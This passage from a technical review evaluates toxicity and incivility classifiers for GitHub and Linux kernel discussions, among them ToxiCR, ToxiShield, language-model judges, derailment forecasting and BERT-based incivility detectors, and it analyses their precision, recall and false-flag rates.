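Training on code review greatly reduced the problem with technical words, but they still caused about 150 of the false positives. The same words now also cause ToxiCR to miss some toxic comments. Most reviewers who write "junk" mean leftover data, so ToxiCR learned to treat the word as harmless and missed "I don't actually need all this junk...", which the raters read as harsh criticism of someone's code. STRUDEL's fixed word list had the same weakness.

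Rare words caused further misses. ToxiCR missed a remark about "uneducated programmers" because hardly any training comments contained "uneducated", and it missed most attacks on people's identity for the same reason. One of these called a variable name the "most australian dummy var name ever!" Identity attacks may be among the worst comments in the collection for the developers they target, but they are so rare that missing them has almost no effect on the F1 score.

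When a long comment is flagged, a moderator also has to work out which words caused the flag. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023) presents a companion tool that marks them. Annotators highlighted the toxic passages in the 3,757 toxic comments, and the best model, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reached an F1 score of 0.88 at finding them. The highlighting could also help a moderator quickly dismiss a wrong flag, for instance if the only marked word is the name of a command.

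### The check on 101.5 million GitHub comments

The 2025 study of toxicity on GitHub by Sarker and colleagues is a better guide to ToxiCR's precision on everyday discussion. They ran ToxiCR on 101.5 million comments from 16 million pull requests in 2,828 projects, and it flagged about 756,000 of them (0.74%). Two raters read a random sample of 600 flagged comments and judged 532 toxic, a precision of about 89%.

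This is far better than the cross-validation results would suggest. With a false-positive rate of 2.2%, ToxiCR would have wrongly flagged about 2.2 million comments, nearly three times as many as it flagged in total. The 68 errors among the 600 flags imply about 86,000 wrong flags, so the false-positive rate on ordinary pull requests was about 0.085%, roughly 26 times lower than in cross-validation. This is probably because the sampling for the cross-validation data favoured harmless comments that look toxic.

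Most of a classifier's flags can therefore be correct even when fewer than 1% of comments are toxic, if its false-positive rate is low enough.

The 89% figure may overstate ToxiCR's precision. The raters knew that ToxiCR had flagged every comment, which may have made them readier to agree. They also used the rubric that ToxiCR had learned from, which not every project would share. The raters found object-directed toxicity, meaning anger or profanity aimed at software, in 49 of the 532 toxic comments. One writer, for example, called an image in a game "beyond horrid" and offered to replace it. For a project that doesn't object to such remarks, the precision could be as low as 80%. Swearing raises the same issue, since the sample included several hundred gaming projects and the researchers note that many of these do not consider profanity offensive.

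The 600 comments also came from the flagged comments of all projects combined, so most were from projects with a lot of toxicity. In 324 of the projects, ToxiCR flagged fewer than two in every 10,000 comments, and nobody has measured how many of those flags were correct.

Recall is harder to check because it requires reading a very large number of unflagged comments. The researchers instead took 896 sentences from locked GitHub issues that Ferreira and colleagues had labelled uncivil in an earlier study, and relabelled them with the toxicity rubric. ToxiCR caught 87% of those they judged toxic. However, maintainers had locked these threads, so the hostility in them was probably easier to notice than most. On the pull requests, a recall of 87% would mean that about one in 1,000 unflagged comments was toxic. If five in 1,000 were, recall would be only 57%. The study has no data to distinguish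 between these two cases.

### ToxiShield and its 38,761 comments

Two of ToxiCR's builders also worked on *ToxiShield* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension for GitHub pull requests that is meant to work while a developer is still typing. A classifier checks each comment, and other modules explain the problem and suggest a more civil wording. The team wanted the classifier to recognise more than swearing, which made up nearly half of the toxic examples in ToxiCR's dataset.

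ToxiShield's toxic examples came from about 15 million pull-request comments from the 2025 study. A version of ToxiCR, retrained on its original dataset plus 4,700 comments from another study, scored all 15 million for toxicity. Scores between 0.10 and 1 were divided into five equal bands. One annotator read comments from each band until they had found 2,100 toxic ones in it, and a second annotator rejected 380 of the resulting 10,500, leaving 10,120. The low-scoring bands supplied examples of condescension such as "Please try to understand the code you're commenting on."

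To collect non-toxic comments, the researchers separately drew 30,000 at random from the 15 million, and the first annotator confirmed that they were not toxic. A keyword filter then removed 1,359 that contained profanity, leaving 28,641. In the full collection of 38,761 comments, 26% are toxic.

The keyword filter may have made the training data worse. It removed 4.5% of a random sample that a person had just read and approved, whereas ToxiCR had flagged only 0.74% of comments in the 2025 study, so many of the matches were probably words with an innocent technical meaning. The researchers also seem to have discarded the comments that scored fairly high but that the annotator judged harmless, since the 28,641 are what remained of the random sample. The classifier was therefore trained on many subtle examples of toxicity but probably very few harmless comments that look toxic, while ToxiCR's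 collection had many of them. The test data came from the same collection as the training data, so it would not have exposed this weakness.

### The classifier's results and errors

The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 80% of the comments, used 10% to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 10%. The model processes at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each comment. On the test comments, it had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.96. Its F1 score was 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the original ToxiCR and 0.64 for the large language model GPT-4o, which was not trained on the collection.

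In this comparison, ToxiCR wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless test comments, or about 315. If those comments were a random sample of ordinary discussion, the rate from the 2025 study would give only two or three. Perhaps the researchers ran a different version of ToxiCR, or the harmless comments were less random than the description suggests. Until someone explains the gap, it is unclear how much better ToxiShield is than ToxiCR.

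ToxiShield's classifier made 59 errors on the 3,877 test comments. It wrongly flagged 23 of the harmless comments (0.8%) and missed 36 toxic ones. Anindya and colleagues found four causes.

| Cause | Wrong flags | Misses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread tone or context | 15 | 29 | Flagged: "this thing is still just terrible, average of 9s" |
| Technical terms | 6 | 4 | Flagged: "convert anal.autoname into 'int'", where "anal" is short for "analysis" |
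| Self-deprecation | 2 | 2 | Flagged: "will do when I'm not drunk" |
| Disguised swearing | 0 | 1 | Missed: a swear word with spaces between its letters |

As with ToxiCR, most errors came from tone and context. The classifier flagged valid technical criticism that contained negative words and missed mockery that contained positive ones. Some of the labels are debatable. One missed comment, about pizza-flavoured ice cream, ended "you tell me that isn't a hilarious notion", and it is hard to see why it was labelled toxic without the rest of the thread.

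*Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), a two-page companion paper, gives another example. A reviewer suggested renaming something in a game's code to "is_disgusting_for". The old name implied that an item was disgusted by the person picking it up. The system treated this helpful remark as toxic because the new name contained "disgusting". The paper lists the case among the rewriting module's errors, so the classifier itself may not have made the mistake.

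BERT's standard text splitter treats an underscore as punctuation, so a word like "disgusting" inside an identifier can reach the model as a separate word. ToxiCR splits identifiers deliberately. Splitting exposes insults hidden in names, along with ordinary words that describe what the code does.

### The test on 5,000 GitHub conversations

All the results for ToxiShield so far come from its builders' own collection. The only outside test is part of the GitHub study by Rahman and colleagues. That study covers 124,757 English-language conversations (84,866 issues and 39,891 pull requests) begun between January 2024 and January 2025, each with at least one reply. They come from 340 projects, each with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), at least 100 issues, recent activity, and either a locked conversation or a code of conduct.

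A language model labelled the corpus, and the researchers reviewed by hand the 1.5% of conversations that a second program marked as doubtful. In the final count, 946 conversations (0.76%) were toxic. The published acceptance figures imply that 223 of these were pull requests, which makes the rate about 0.56% for pull requests and 0.85% for issues. A later check suggested that some toxic conversations had been missed. Given that check's margin of error, the true overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to just under 1%.

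For that check, the researchers drew 5,000 conversations that the second program had not marked as doubtful. The language model had labelled 4,800 of them non-toxic and 200 toxic. Annotators found four errors among the non-toxic labels and seven among the toxic ones, so 197 of the conversations were toxic. The researchers then trained ToxiShield's classifier with its public code and data and ran it on the same 5,000 conversations. Its F1 score for toxic conversations was 0.148, compared with 0.97 on its own test data.

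The paper gives several summary scores for ToxiShield but no counts of correct and wrong flags. The counts can be worked out. The micro F1 score was 0.843, and when every text gets exactly one of two labels, micro F1 equals accuracy. ToxiShield therefore got 15.7% of the 5,000 conversations wrong, which is 785. For the toxic class,

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly flagged)

The last two terms add up to 785. Solving for an F1 of 0.148 gives 68 of the 197 toxic conversations caught, so the classifier missed 129. The remaining 656 errors must be wrong flags. The counts in the table are reconstructed this way, not published, but rounding in the published scores could change the number of wrong flags by only two or three.

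| Reconstructed counts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 68 | 129 | 197 |
| Non-toxic | 656 | 4,147 | 4,803 |
| Total | 724 | 4,276 | 5,000 |

ToxiShield's precision was therefore about 9%, meaning that more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong. Random flagging would have had a precision of about 4%. ToxiShield's recall was 35% and its false-positive rate was 13.7%.

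The reconstruction also reproduces the published macro F1 score of 0.531, the plain average of the scores for the two classes. It does not reproduce the published weighted F1 score of 0.803, since weighting each class by its true size gives 0.883. Weighting by the number of conversations that ToxiShield put in each class, 724 and 4,276, does give 0.803. Someone may have swapped the true labels and the predictions when calculating the scores, which would produce this result and leave the other three scores unchanged. That is a guess, but if it is right, the published weighted score also supports the reconstruction.

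Even 9% is too high for everyday use, because 3.9% of the sample was toxic and only 0.76% of the corpus. Putting the corpus rate into the precision formula gives

0.345 × 0.0076 / (0.345 × 0.0076 + 0.137 × 0.9924) ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. On the full corpus, ToxiShield would catch roughly 330 toxic conversations and wrongly flag about 17,000 harmless ones.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Rahman and colleagues tested ToxiShield on a kind of text it wasn't built for. They gave it whole conversations, about two thirds of them issues, where users often complain about software that doesn't work. Its training data consisted of single pull-request comments with a median length of about 80 characters, according to imranraad's *Model Card for toxishield*, which documents a retrained version of the classifier. The card warns that nobody has validated the model on other kinds of text and recommends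 that a person review its flags.

Thread length could explain many of the misses. If the researchers kept the limit of 128 tokens, the classifier processed only the start of longer threads, which would exclude an insult in the sixth comment. A quarter of the toxic conversations in the corpus have eight or more comments.

Length is a weaker explanation for the wrong flags. If ToxiShield wrongly flagged 0.8% of single comments, as in its builders' test, and flagged a thread whenever it flagged any of the comments, it would wrongly flag about 2.4% of three-comment threads, the median length in the corpus. The reconstructed rate is 13.7%, which would require an error rate of nearly 5% per comment. Combining comments into one text may confuse the classifier in other ways, but it probably also makes more errors on ordinary GitHub discussion than it did in its builders' test. Its training data contained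 almost no harmless look-alikes, which would explain this. Consistent with that explanation, Rahman and colleagues report that it often flagged isolated frustration or negative wording regardless of the surrounding discussion.

The two teams also define toxicity differently. ToxiShield's definition includes object-directed toxicity, while Rahman and colleagues accept harsh criticism of code if it stays professional. Some of the 656 wrong flags may therefore be correct under ToxiShield's definition, but the paper gives no breakdown showing how many.

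Other features of the test favoured the rival pipeline, whose automated part scored 0.972 on the same sample. The sample left out every conversation that the pipeline had marked as doubtful, which its language model was most likely to get wrong. Reviewers corrected 169 labels in these conversations. Counting those corrections as errors would lower the language model's F1 score on the full corpus to about 0.90, before allowing for undetected mistakes.

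The exclusion probably made little difference to ToxiShield's false-positive rate, because the excluded conversations were only 1.5% of the corpus. Its recall might have been even lower with them included, since toxicity that is hard for one model to recognise is often hard for another.

The annotators judged whether the language model's existing labels were correct, which may have nudged them towards accepting those labels. Their kappa was 0.978 on the 500 conversations that both read, compared with 0.78 on the doubtful ones. The 500 conversations may have been easier to label, but a shared tendency to accept the model's label would also raise agreement.

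This could have caused some of ToxiShield's correct flags to be counted as false positives, but too few to explain its low precision. If the annotators had missed toxicity in 1% of the 4,800 conversations labelled non-toxic, which is 12 times the error rate they reported, and ToxiShield had flagged all 48, its precision on the sample would still be only 16%. For half of its flags to be correct, about 6% of ordinary GitHub conversations would have to be toxic, many times more than any of these studies has found.

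Rahman and colleagues describe the comparison as a "positioning baseline" rather than a full benchmark. It is good evidence against running ToxiShield on whole threads, but only indirect evidence about how it performs on single comments, which is how the browser extension uses it. A more direct test would split the 5,000 conversations into comments, run both ToxiShield and ToxiCR on them, and have people who can't see the flags label a sample. The current figures, 89% for ToxiCR and 9% for ToxiShield, are not comparable because the first is a share of flagged comments and the second a share of flagged conversations, under different definitions of toxicity.

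## Large language models as judges of GitHub conversations

ToxiCR and ToxiShield were trained on thousands of comments labelled by people. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, can classify comments without this training. Someone writes a prompt containing a definition of toxicity, the comment or thread, and a request for a label. The model's weights stay fixed, so changing the classifier means rewriting the prompt. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, or few-shot if the prompt includes labelled examples.

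*Combating Toxic Language* gives a typical prompt, which instructs the model to read a code review comment and answer "Yes" if any part contains "rude, offensive, or disrespectful language", and otherwise "No". At 2025 prices, checking 60 comments with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would have cost about one cent. The user chooses a temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Near 0, the model almost always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but at higher settings it may flag a comment on one run and not on the next.

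### ChatGPT in 2023

Mishra and Chatterjee (2023), in *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,597 issue comments that Raman and colleagues had labelled. Of the 15 prompts they tried, the most successful asked only whether a "software developer conversation" contained any toxicity, yes or no. With that prompt and a temperature of 0.2, the model caught 96 of the 102 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 100 of the 1,495 others, for a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.49. A longer prompt that defined four grades of toxicity had lower recall (0.78) and precision (0.33), possibly in part because the researchers counted "slightly toxic or hard to say" as a flag.

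The researchers then read all 106 errors and attributed 46 to mistakes in the human labels. One of these comments was labelled non-toxic but ended with "people should listen!!!" If all 46 were toxic comments that the model had correctly flagged, its precision would rise to 0.72. But the researchers rechecked only the cases where the model and the labels disagreed, so they would have missed any harmless comment that both had called toxic.

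The model also wrongly flagged sarcasm and blunt remarks that contained no offensive word, such as "You have nobody to blame but yourself." The few comments it missed were mostly arrogant or passive-aggressive. One came from a writer who locked a thread after saying it had been "a mistake trying to engage with you". In six cases the model gave no usable answer, and one reply contained an apology that the question required "subjective analysis".

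### Later models flag less and miss more

Most later models made the opposite error and missed toxic comments. According to imranraad's model card, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.49 on ToxiShield's test comments. By those figures, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 20 of some 2,865 harmless comments, close to the 23 that ToxiShield's own classifier wrongly flagged. But it missed about 515 toxic comments, while ToxiShield missed 36.

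*Combating Toxic Language* reports a test of three models on ToxiCR's collection of code review comments. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 2–3% of the harmless comments, about the same share as ToxiCR in cross-validation, but missed 80% of the toxic ones, while ToxiCR missed 13%.

Dev, Sultana and Bosu (2025), in *Beyond Binary Moderation*, looked for sexism and misogyny in 1,440 GitHub comments. With their best prompt, GPT-4o wrongly flagged six of 1,000 neutral comments and missed 103 of 440 harmful ones. They had revised the prompt 20 times, guided by the model's errors on this kind of data, so GPT-4o would probably do somewhat worse on new comments.

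Rahman and colleagues gave whole conversations to Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. It flagged none of 696 non-toxic conversations as toxic, but it detected only 101 of 202 toxic ones.

| Model | Text | Precision | Recall | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Issue comments | 0.49 | 0.94 | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | ToxiShield's test comments | 0.96 | 0.49 | about 0.7% |
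| GPT-4.1 | ToxiCR's review comments | 0.67 | 0.20 | 2–3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | ToxiCR's review comments | 0.73 | 0.40 | about 4% |
| DeepSeek-chat | ToxiCR's review comments | 0.59 | 0.54 | about 9% |
| GPT-4o | Comments checked for sexism | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | Whole conversations | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |

The models cannot be ranked by comparing rows, because the collections differ in difficulty and in their share of toxic texts. The figures for the three models on ToxiCR's comments are also somewhat doubtful. According to the paper, each model labelled the full collection, but the counts in its significance tests fit samples of about 3,000 comments for GPT-4.1 and 10,500 for Gemini.

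Nemotron wrongly flagged none of the 696 harmless conversations, which is encouraging for developers who worry about wrong flags, but 696 is too few to rule out a small error rate. A model that wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless conversations would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of 696. If 0.76% of conversations are toxic, as in Rahman and colleagues' corpus, about half of the flags from a model with that error rate and Nemotron's recall would be wrong.

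### What the models miss

Some of the missed toxicity is covert. In a test by Dev and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled as neutral 21 of 40 comments that belittled someone's skill or intelligence, a category they illustrate with "Seriously, do you even know how pointers work?" It also missed "another high school girl" and "added Mean Girls". Its stated reason in such cases was that the words themselves were neutral. When Anindya and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort 1,200 comments by type of toxicity, its average F1 score was only 0.42. The models in that test recognised profanity well but often confused anger at software with insults, trolling or harmless text.

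This kind of condescension is common in open source, so a project that relied on such a model would fail to help many of the people being condescended to.

Other misses are disagreements about the definition of toxicity. All three models in *Combating Toxic Language* labelled "yeah that sucked, fixed. Done." and "confused the hell out of me" non-toxic. ToxiCR's rubric counts all swearing as toxic, but the prompt didn't mention swearing, so a person given that prompt might well have done the same. GPT-4.1's recall of 0.20 therefore partly reflects the mismatch between the prompt and the rubric. Adding six labelled examples to the prompt left its recall at 0.20 and lowered its precision to 0.40, perhaps because the examples came from issue threads and not from code review.

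This explanation works less well for Nemotron. In *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) used Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which does not depend on swearing, for their collection of 898 conversations. They took most of the toxic conversations from locked threads and drew the others at random from the same projects. GPT-4o first flagged comments as toxic, and two people then checked those comments. The labels therefore leave out any toxicity that GPT-4o missed, and Nemotron still missed half of the toxicity that was labelled.

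The wording of the prompt affects the balance between wrong flags and misses. In two of their 20 prompt versions, Dev and colleagues told the models to treat ambiguous comments as harmful, which reduced misses. No model recognised any examples of "victim blaming" until they gave the category a more concrete name, "dismissing". With that name, a fuller definition and new examples, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.86 for the category.

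A language model given a broad prompt can still flag many threads that aren't toxic. For *Silent Is Not Actually Silent*, researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B definitions of both toxicity and incivility, and asked how likely each of 8,723 bug-report threads was to be toxic. It scored 789 of them at 0.7 or higher. The researchers read 203 threads, including 165 that Llama had flagged. Only 59 of those 165 (36%) were toxic. ToxiCR had also flagged most of the 203, so Llama's precision on all 789 may have been even lower. Some of the two tools' wrong flags came from offensive-looking strings, such as "nerd-font", in stack traces (the lists of function calls that a crashing program prints).

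Language models therefore tended to flag too little in several tests, but this is not a fixed property of such models. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so their error rates should not be assumed to apply to those models. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) reports perfect agreement between a language model and human annotators on the civility of code review comments, but this is weak evidence about detecting covert hostility unless the sample contained a good deal of it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an agent that would monitor the tone of review comments and take corrective action when it detects toxicity. It cites Mishra and Chatterjee as evidence that language models can handle context-dependent language, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had trouble with such language in their study.

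### Sending the doubtful cases to people

If a model misses covert toxicity, people could read the conversations it most likely mislabeled, but these are hard to find among more than 100,000 others. Rahman and colleagues built a pipeline to find them and used it to label their corpus of GitHub conversations.

One call to Ministral 14B, a language model small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware, returns a label and eight scores from 0 to 10.

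| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Person hostility | Insults and name-calling aimed at people |
| Process hostility | Strongly negative language about code, tools or decisions |
| Dismissiveness | Refusing to engage with someone's concern |
| Escalation | Growing tension without open abuse |
| Subtle criticism | Mild or indirect disapproval |
| Hostility density | Amount of personal hostility relative to the length of the thread |
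| Resolution language | Signs of agreement or calming down |
| Behaviour callout | Someone naming bad behaviour, as in "that's rude" |

A random forest then uses the eight scores to predict whether Ministral's label is likely to be wrong. Rahman and colleagues trained it on the 898 conversations, comparing Ministral's labels with human ones. In cross-validation, it flagged 80 conversations for review, including 54 of Ministral's 78 errors. It relied most on escalation, subtle criticism and process hostility, and hardly at all on personal hostility, since plain insults are easier to label than threads that slowly grow tense.

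The random forest selected 1,874 conversations, or 1.5% of the corpus. Two researchers read them, along with Ministral's label and explanation, and changed 169 labels, 155 from non-toxic to toxic and 14 from toxic to non-toxic. The review took about 16 hours in all, or roughly half a minute per conversation, which is enough for a short thread but leaves little time to follow a long quarrel.

The paper doesn't give Ministral's precision and recall on the whole corpus, but we can estimate them from its counts. Ministral labelled 805 conversations toxic. The reviewers overturned 14 of these labels, and a spot check of conversations that the random forest had not selected found 3.5% of the toxic labels wrong, which would add about 28 errors. About 763 of the 805 labels would then be correct, for a precision of about 95%, with one wrong flag for every 3,000 harmless conversations. The reviewers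 also found 155 toxic conversations that Ministral had missed, and there would be about 100 more if the error rate in the spot check holds for the rest of the corpus. That gives a recall of about 75%, though it could be anywhere from 65% to 81% because the spot check found few misses.

These are good results for a small model on ordinary GitHub discussion, and they fit the pattern of few false positives and more false negatives. They may be somewhat inflated because the reviewers could see the model's labels.

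Ministral missed toxicity more often in long threads. In its uncorrected labels, toxic conversations looked hardly longer than others, so a researcher who trusted those labels would nearly have missed the connection between toxicity and length. Correcting the labels made the measured effect two and a half times as large, though it was still small.

### Why confidence and second opinions did not help

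Asking the model to rate its confidence is a simpler way to look for errors, but a moderator can't use the ratings to decide which flags to double-check. Rahman and colleagues had Ministral rate its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate prompt. Reviewing every label with a confidence below 7 would have found no errors. The best cut-off, 9, selected 15 of the 898 conversations, and only six of those 15 were mislabelled.

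The comparison with the random forest is less direct than the paper suggests, because the two methods were tested on different sets of errors. The paper's percentages imply that Ministral made 42 errors with the prompt that asked for confidence, but 78 with the prompt that asked for the eight scores. Asking for eight scores at once may also have made the labels worse.

The researchers also tried a second language model, Qwen3 14B, and treated any disagreement with Ministral as a warning that the label might be wrong. The models disagreed on 87 conversations, but Ministral was wrong in only about four of those. Qwen also made Ministral's other 74 or so mistakes, so agreement between models is poor evidence that a label is right, at least for these two.

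### Forecasting which threads will turn toxic

All the classifiers so far detect toxicity that someone has already written. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) tried to predict toxicity by looking for derailment points, which are comments where a productive conversation turns negative before anyone has written something toxic. In their main example, the derailment point is a contributor's comment mocking an outside participant, who responds first with frustration and then with an insult.

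Their collection contains 159 derailed threads, mostly from conversations that maintainers had locked, and 207 non-toxic threads from the same projects. In the derailed threads, the first toxic comment typically came three comments after the first derailment point. It came within 24 hours in 64% of these threads and after more than a week in a quarter.

The method uses two prompts. With the first, a language model summarizes how the participants treat each other. The prompt guides the model through the participants' intentions, rhetorical tactics, changes in tone and triggers of tension, and forbids quotations and any mention of the technical content. With the second, a language model uses only this summary to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the conversation will become toxic.

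With Qwen 2.5 32B and a threshold of 0.3, the method had a precision of 0.945, a recall of 0.862 and an F1 score of 0.901. It missed 22 derailed threads and raised eight false alarms. Llama 3.3 70B reached an F1 score of 0.852, while CRAFT, an older neural network for forecasting derailment, scored 0.580. An earlier attempt by the same group had reached 0.70 on the larger collection of 898 conversations. On 308 threads from Raman and colleagues' data, Qwen's F1 score fell to 0.797.

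The scores are not real probabilities. Nearly 95% of the threads that scored 0.3 or higher later became toxic, compared with 43% of all threads in the collection. A threshold of 0.5 would have cut recall to 0.478, so users of the method have to find a suitable threshold by trial.

Three features of the test make forecasting look easier than it would be in practice.

- The researchers left out 34 threads in which toxicity came without warning. If Qwen missed all of these, its recall would fall from 86% to 71%. They also left out threads whose opening post was toxic, which no forecast can catch.
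- For toxic threads, the model read everything up to the last comment before the first toxic one. A live system doesn't know when that moment has come. It would have to run again and again as a thread grows, with a new chance of a false alarm each time.
- The paper describes cutting off only the toxic threads. If the model read the non-toxic ones to the end, it could often see that the argument had been settled.

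The rarity of toxic conversations lowers precision here too. The eight false alarms are 3.9% of the non-toxic threads. If 0.76% of conversations become toxic, that false-alarm rate and a recall of 86% give a precision of about 15%, so roughly six in seven warnings would be about threads that would have stayed civil. With the error rates from Raman and colleagues' threads, precision would be about 8%.

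### Flagging people for what a thread may become

A forecast that a thread will turn toxic is harder for a developer to contest than a wrong flag on a comment, because it concerns something nobody has written yet. It is also hard to check afterwards, because if a moderator steps in and the thread stays calm, the warning may have worked or may have been unnecessary.

The warning signs of derailment are mostly ordinary language in technical disagreements. Imran and colleagues found that 70% of comments at derailment points contained reasoning words such as "because", compared with 61% of regular comments. Second-person pronouns such as "you" appeared in 61% compared with 44%, and question words such as "why" in 57% compared with 44%. These differences are statistically significant but small, and the same words appear in many useful code reviews. Since the summaries leave out the technical content,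 the predictor also can't tell whether a stubborn reviewer is right. In one false alarm, people were calmly discussing a game's repair mechanics, but the summary described their tone as "confrontational".

A forecast of derailment applies to the whole thread, so it may cast suspicion on someone who is merely present or is about to be insulted. Misunderstandings, including those caused by language barriers, set off 17% of the derailments. When a language barrier is the cause, the person who struggles with English may have done nothing wrong.

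Imran and colleagues suggest alerting moderators when the score is above 0.7, and having a bot remind participants to be civil when it is between 0.3 and 0.7. Participants would therefore see the less certain forecasts. In the researchers' test, about 85 derailed threads and seven harmless ones fell into this middle range. If toxicity were as rare as in ordinary GitHub discussion, about nine in ten reminders would go to conversations that were not going to turn toxic.

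## Incivility classifiers for Linux kernel emails and heated GitHub issues

Toxicity classifiers such as ToxiCR often miss hostility that contains no insult or swear word. Incivility also covers impatience and sarcasm, so an incivility classifier could catch more of this hostility, but it might also flag people who are merely blunt. In *Incivility Detection in Open Source Code Review and Issue Discussions*, Ferreira, Rafiq and Cheng (2024) trained such classifiers on Linux kernel mailing list emails and GitHub issue comments that Ferreira and other co-authors had labelled by hand.

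### The two collections

The kernel emails date from January 2018 to March 2019, when Linux creator Linus Torvalds took a break from maintaining the kernel and the project adopted a code of conduct. Ferreira and colleagues chose threads about rejected changes because a rejection suggests conflict. The mailing list doesn't record decisions, so they treated a change as rejected if they could not match it to anything in the kernel's code history. After sampling and checking by hand, they had 262 threads with 1,545 emails.

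The researchers labelled every sentence that conveyed a mood or style of expression, which they call a tone. Of the 1,545 emails, 1,377 had no such sentence, 56 had only civil tones, and 112 had at least one uncivil tone. Uncivil emails therefore made up two thirds of the emails with any tone, but only 7% of all emails.

Maintainers wrote 86 of the 112 uncivil messages. The developer then dropped the discussion or abandoned the change in 24 cases, accepted the criticism in 19, and retaliated in ten. Developers may also fall silent after a polite rejection, but the study did not count how often this happened, so it is unclear how many of the 24 withdrew because of the tone.

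Ferreira, Adams and Cheng (2022) studied all 205 issues that maintainers of 79 GitHub projects had locked as "too heated" in *How heated is it?*. Of the 5,511 comments, 486 (8.8%) were uncivil and 232 had only civil tones. A third of the issues contained no uncivil comments at all. Maintainers may have hidden or deleted the worst comments, or locked the thread before anyone wrote an uncivil one. Ferreira and colleagues therefore warn researchers not to train a classifier on the assumption that locked threads are uncivil.

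Some of the mockery comes from a single quarrel. The team behind Microsoft's code editor VS Code added a Santa hat to an icon for the holidays, then replaced it with a snowflake after a user complained that the hat was offensive. Other users then flooded the project with mocking issues. A classifier trained on these comments may learn to recognise that quarrel better than mockery in general.

In both collections, one person did nearly all the labelling. A second rater checked only texts in which the first had found a tone, covering all of those emails and a fifth of those comments. If the first rater overlooked an uncivil message, the classifier learned to overlook similar messages and was scored as correct when it did.

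### Incivility or ordinary bluntness

The raters looked for the same seven uncivil tones in both collections. Frustration, name calling and impatience were the most common in the kernel emails. The table gives the counts for the issues.

| Tone | Sentences in locked issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 288 | "a lot of people are fed up with it" (issue) |
| Name calling | 222 | Describing someone's documentation as a "completely useless blurb" (kernel) |
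| Mocking | 194 | Advising someone to work on "some more useful projects" (kernel) |
| Irony | 64 | "Only about a year and a half late, nice!" (kernel) |
| Impatience | 55 | "As I have stated multiple times" (issue) |
| Vulgarity | 51 | Any profanity |
| Threat | 18 | Calling a proposal "a complete non-starter" unless its author can solve the problems with it (kernel) |

Many readers would call some of these ordinary bluntness, especially the impatience and the threat. A reviewer who won't accept a change until its author has fixed it is doing a reviewer's job. The kernel study's examples of incivility also include "Did you actually test this?" from a maintainer and "I think that's a pity" from a developer. The raters had read the earlier emails in each thread, so these remarks may have been ruder in context than they look alone.

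For GitHub issues, the researchers changed the rules for several tones. They expanded name calling to include any negative sentence that mentions "you", a username or a company. Under that rule, "you don't know me at all" counts as name calling although it contains no name.

Ehsani, Imran and colleagues (2024) used a similar scheme in a later collection, and their examples are equally mild. For *Incivility in Open Source Projects*, they had 19 students label 5,961 comments from 404 locked threads. Their example of bitter frustration is "Fixing clippy warnings isn't adding anything for users" (Clippy is a program that checks code for common mistakes). Their example of a threat is a final notice to be "honest, respectable, and collaborative", which looks like a moderator trying to restore order. They found 23% of comments uncivil, compared with 8.8% in the earlier collection of locked issues.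 Some of the difference is because they had removed threads that were obviously mislabelled as heated, but their raters may also have counted milder comments as uncivil.

### The two-step classifier

Two classifiers work in the same order as the human raters. The first detects whether an email or comment has any tone. If it does, the second labels its sentences civil or uncivil. A sentence with both kinds of tone counts as uncivil.

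| Collection | Messages without a tone | Messages with a tone | Civil sentences | Uncivil sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel emails | 1,365 | 168 | 117 | 276 |
| Issue comments | 4,793 | 718 | 353 | 896 |

The researchers had only 168 examples of kernel emails that carry a tone, so they added altered copies to the training data. They replaced words with synonyms, inserted synonyms, swapped words and deleted words at random. Each copy kept its original label, although deleting a "not" can turn a compliment into a complaint. They also tried to balance the classes by duplicating examples of the rarer class (oversampling) or discarding examples of the more common one (undersampling).

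The second step learned only from sentences with a tone, which is a weakness of the design. The 168 kernel emails contributed 393 sentences, or just over two each, so most of their purely technical sentences were probably left out. An email with one joke and ten technical sentences would go on to the second step, which would have to label all eleven sentences civil or uncivil. The paper tests each step separately, so its results don't show how often the two together would flag a harmless email.

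The researchers also removed source code, variable names, error traces and emojis from the test texts by hand. A live classifier could not rely on this manual cleaning, and strings of code have caused many false positives in other classifiers.

### BERT against six older methods

Ferreira and colleagues compared BERT with a decision tree, nearest neighbours, logistic regression, naive Bayes, a random forest and a support vector machine. BERT received only the text, while the older methods received word frequencies and facts about the conversation, such as the author's role, the message's position in the thread and the time since the previous message.

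Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four possible outcomes: texts correctly flagged (TP), wrongly flagged (FP), correctly passed (TN) and missed (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

They rescaled it as (MCC + 1) / 2, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | BERT at its best | Six older methods |
|---|---|---|
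| Does a kernel email carry a tone? | 0.94 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Does an issue comment carry a tone? | about 0.9 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Is a kernel sentence civil or uncivil? | about 0.9 | 0.58–0.77 |

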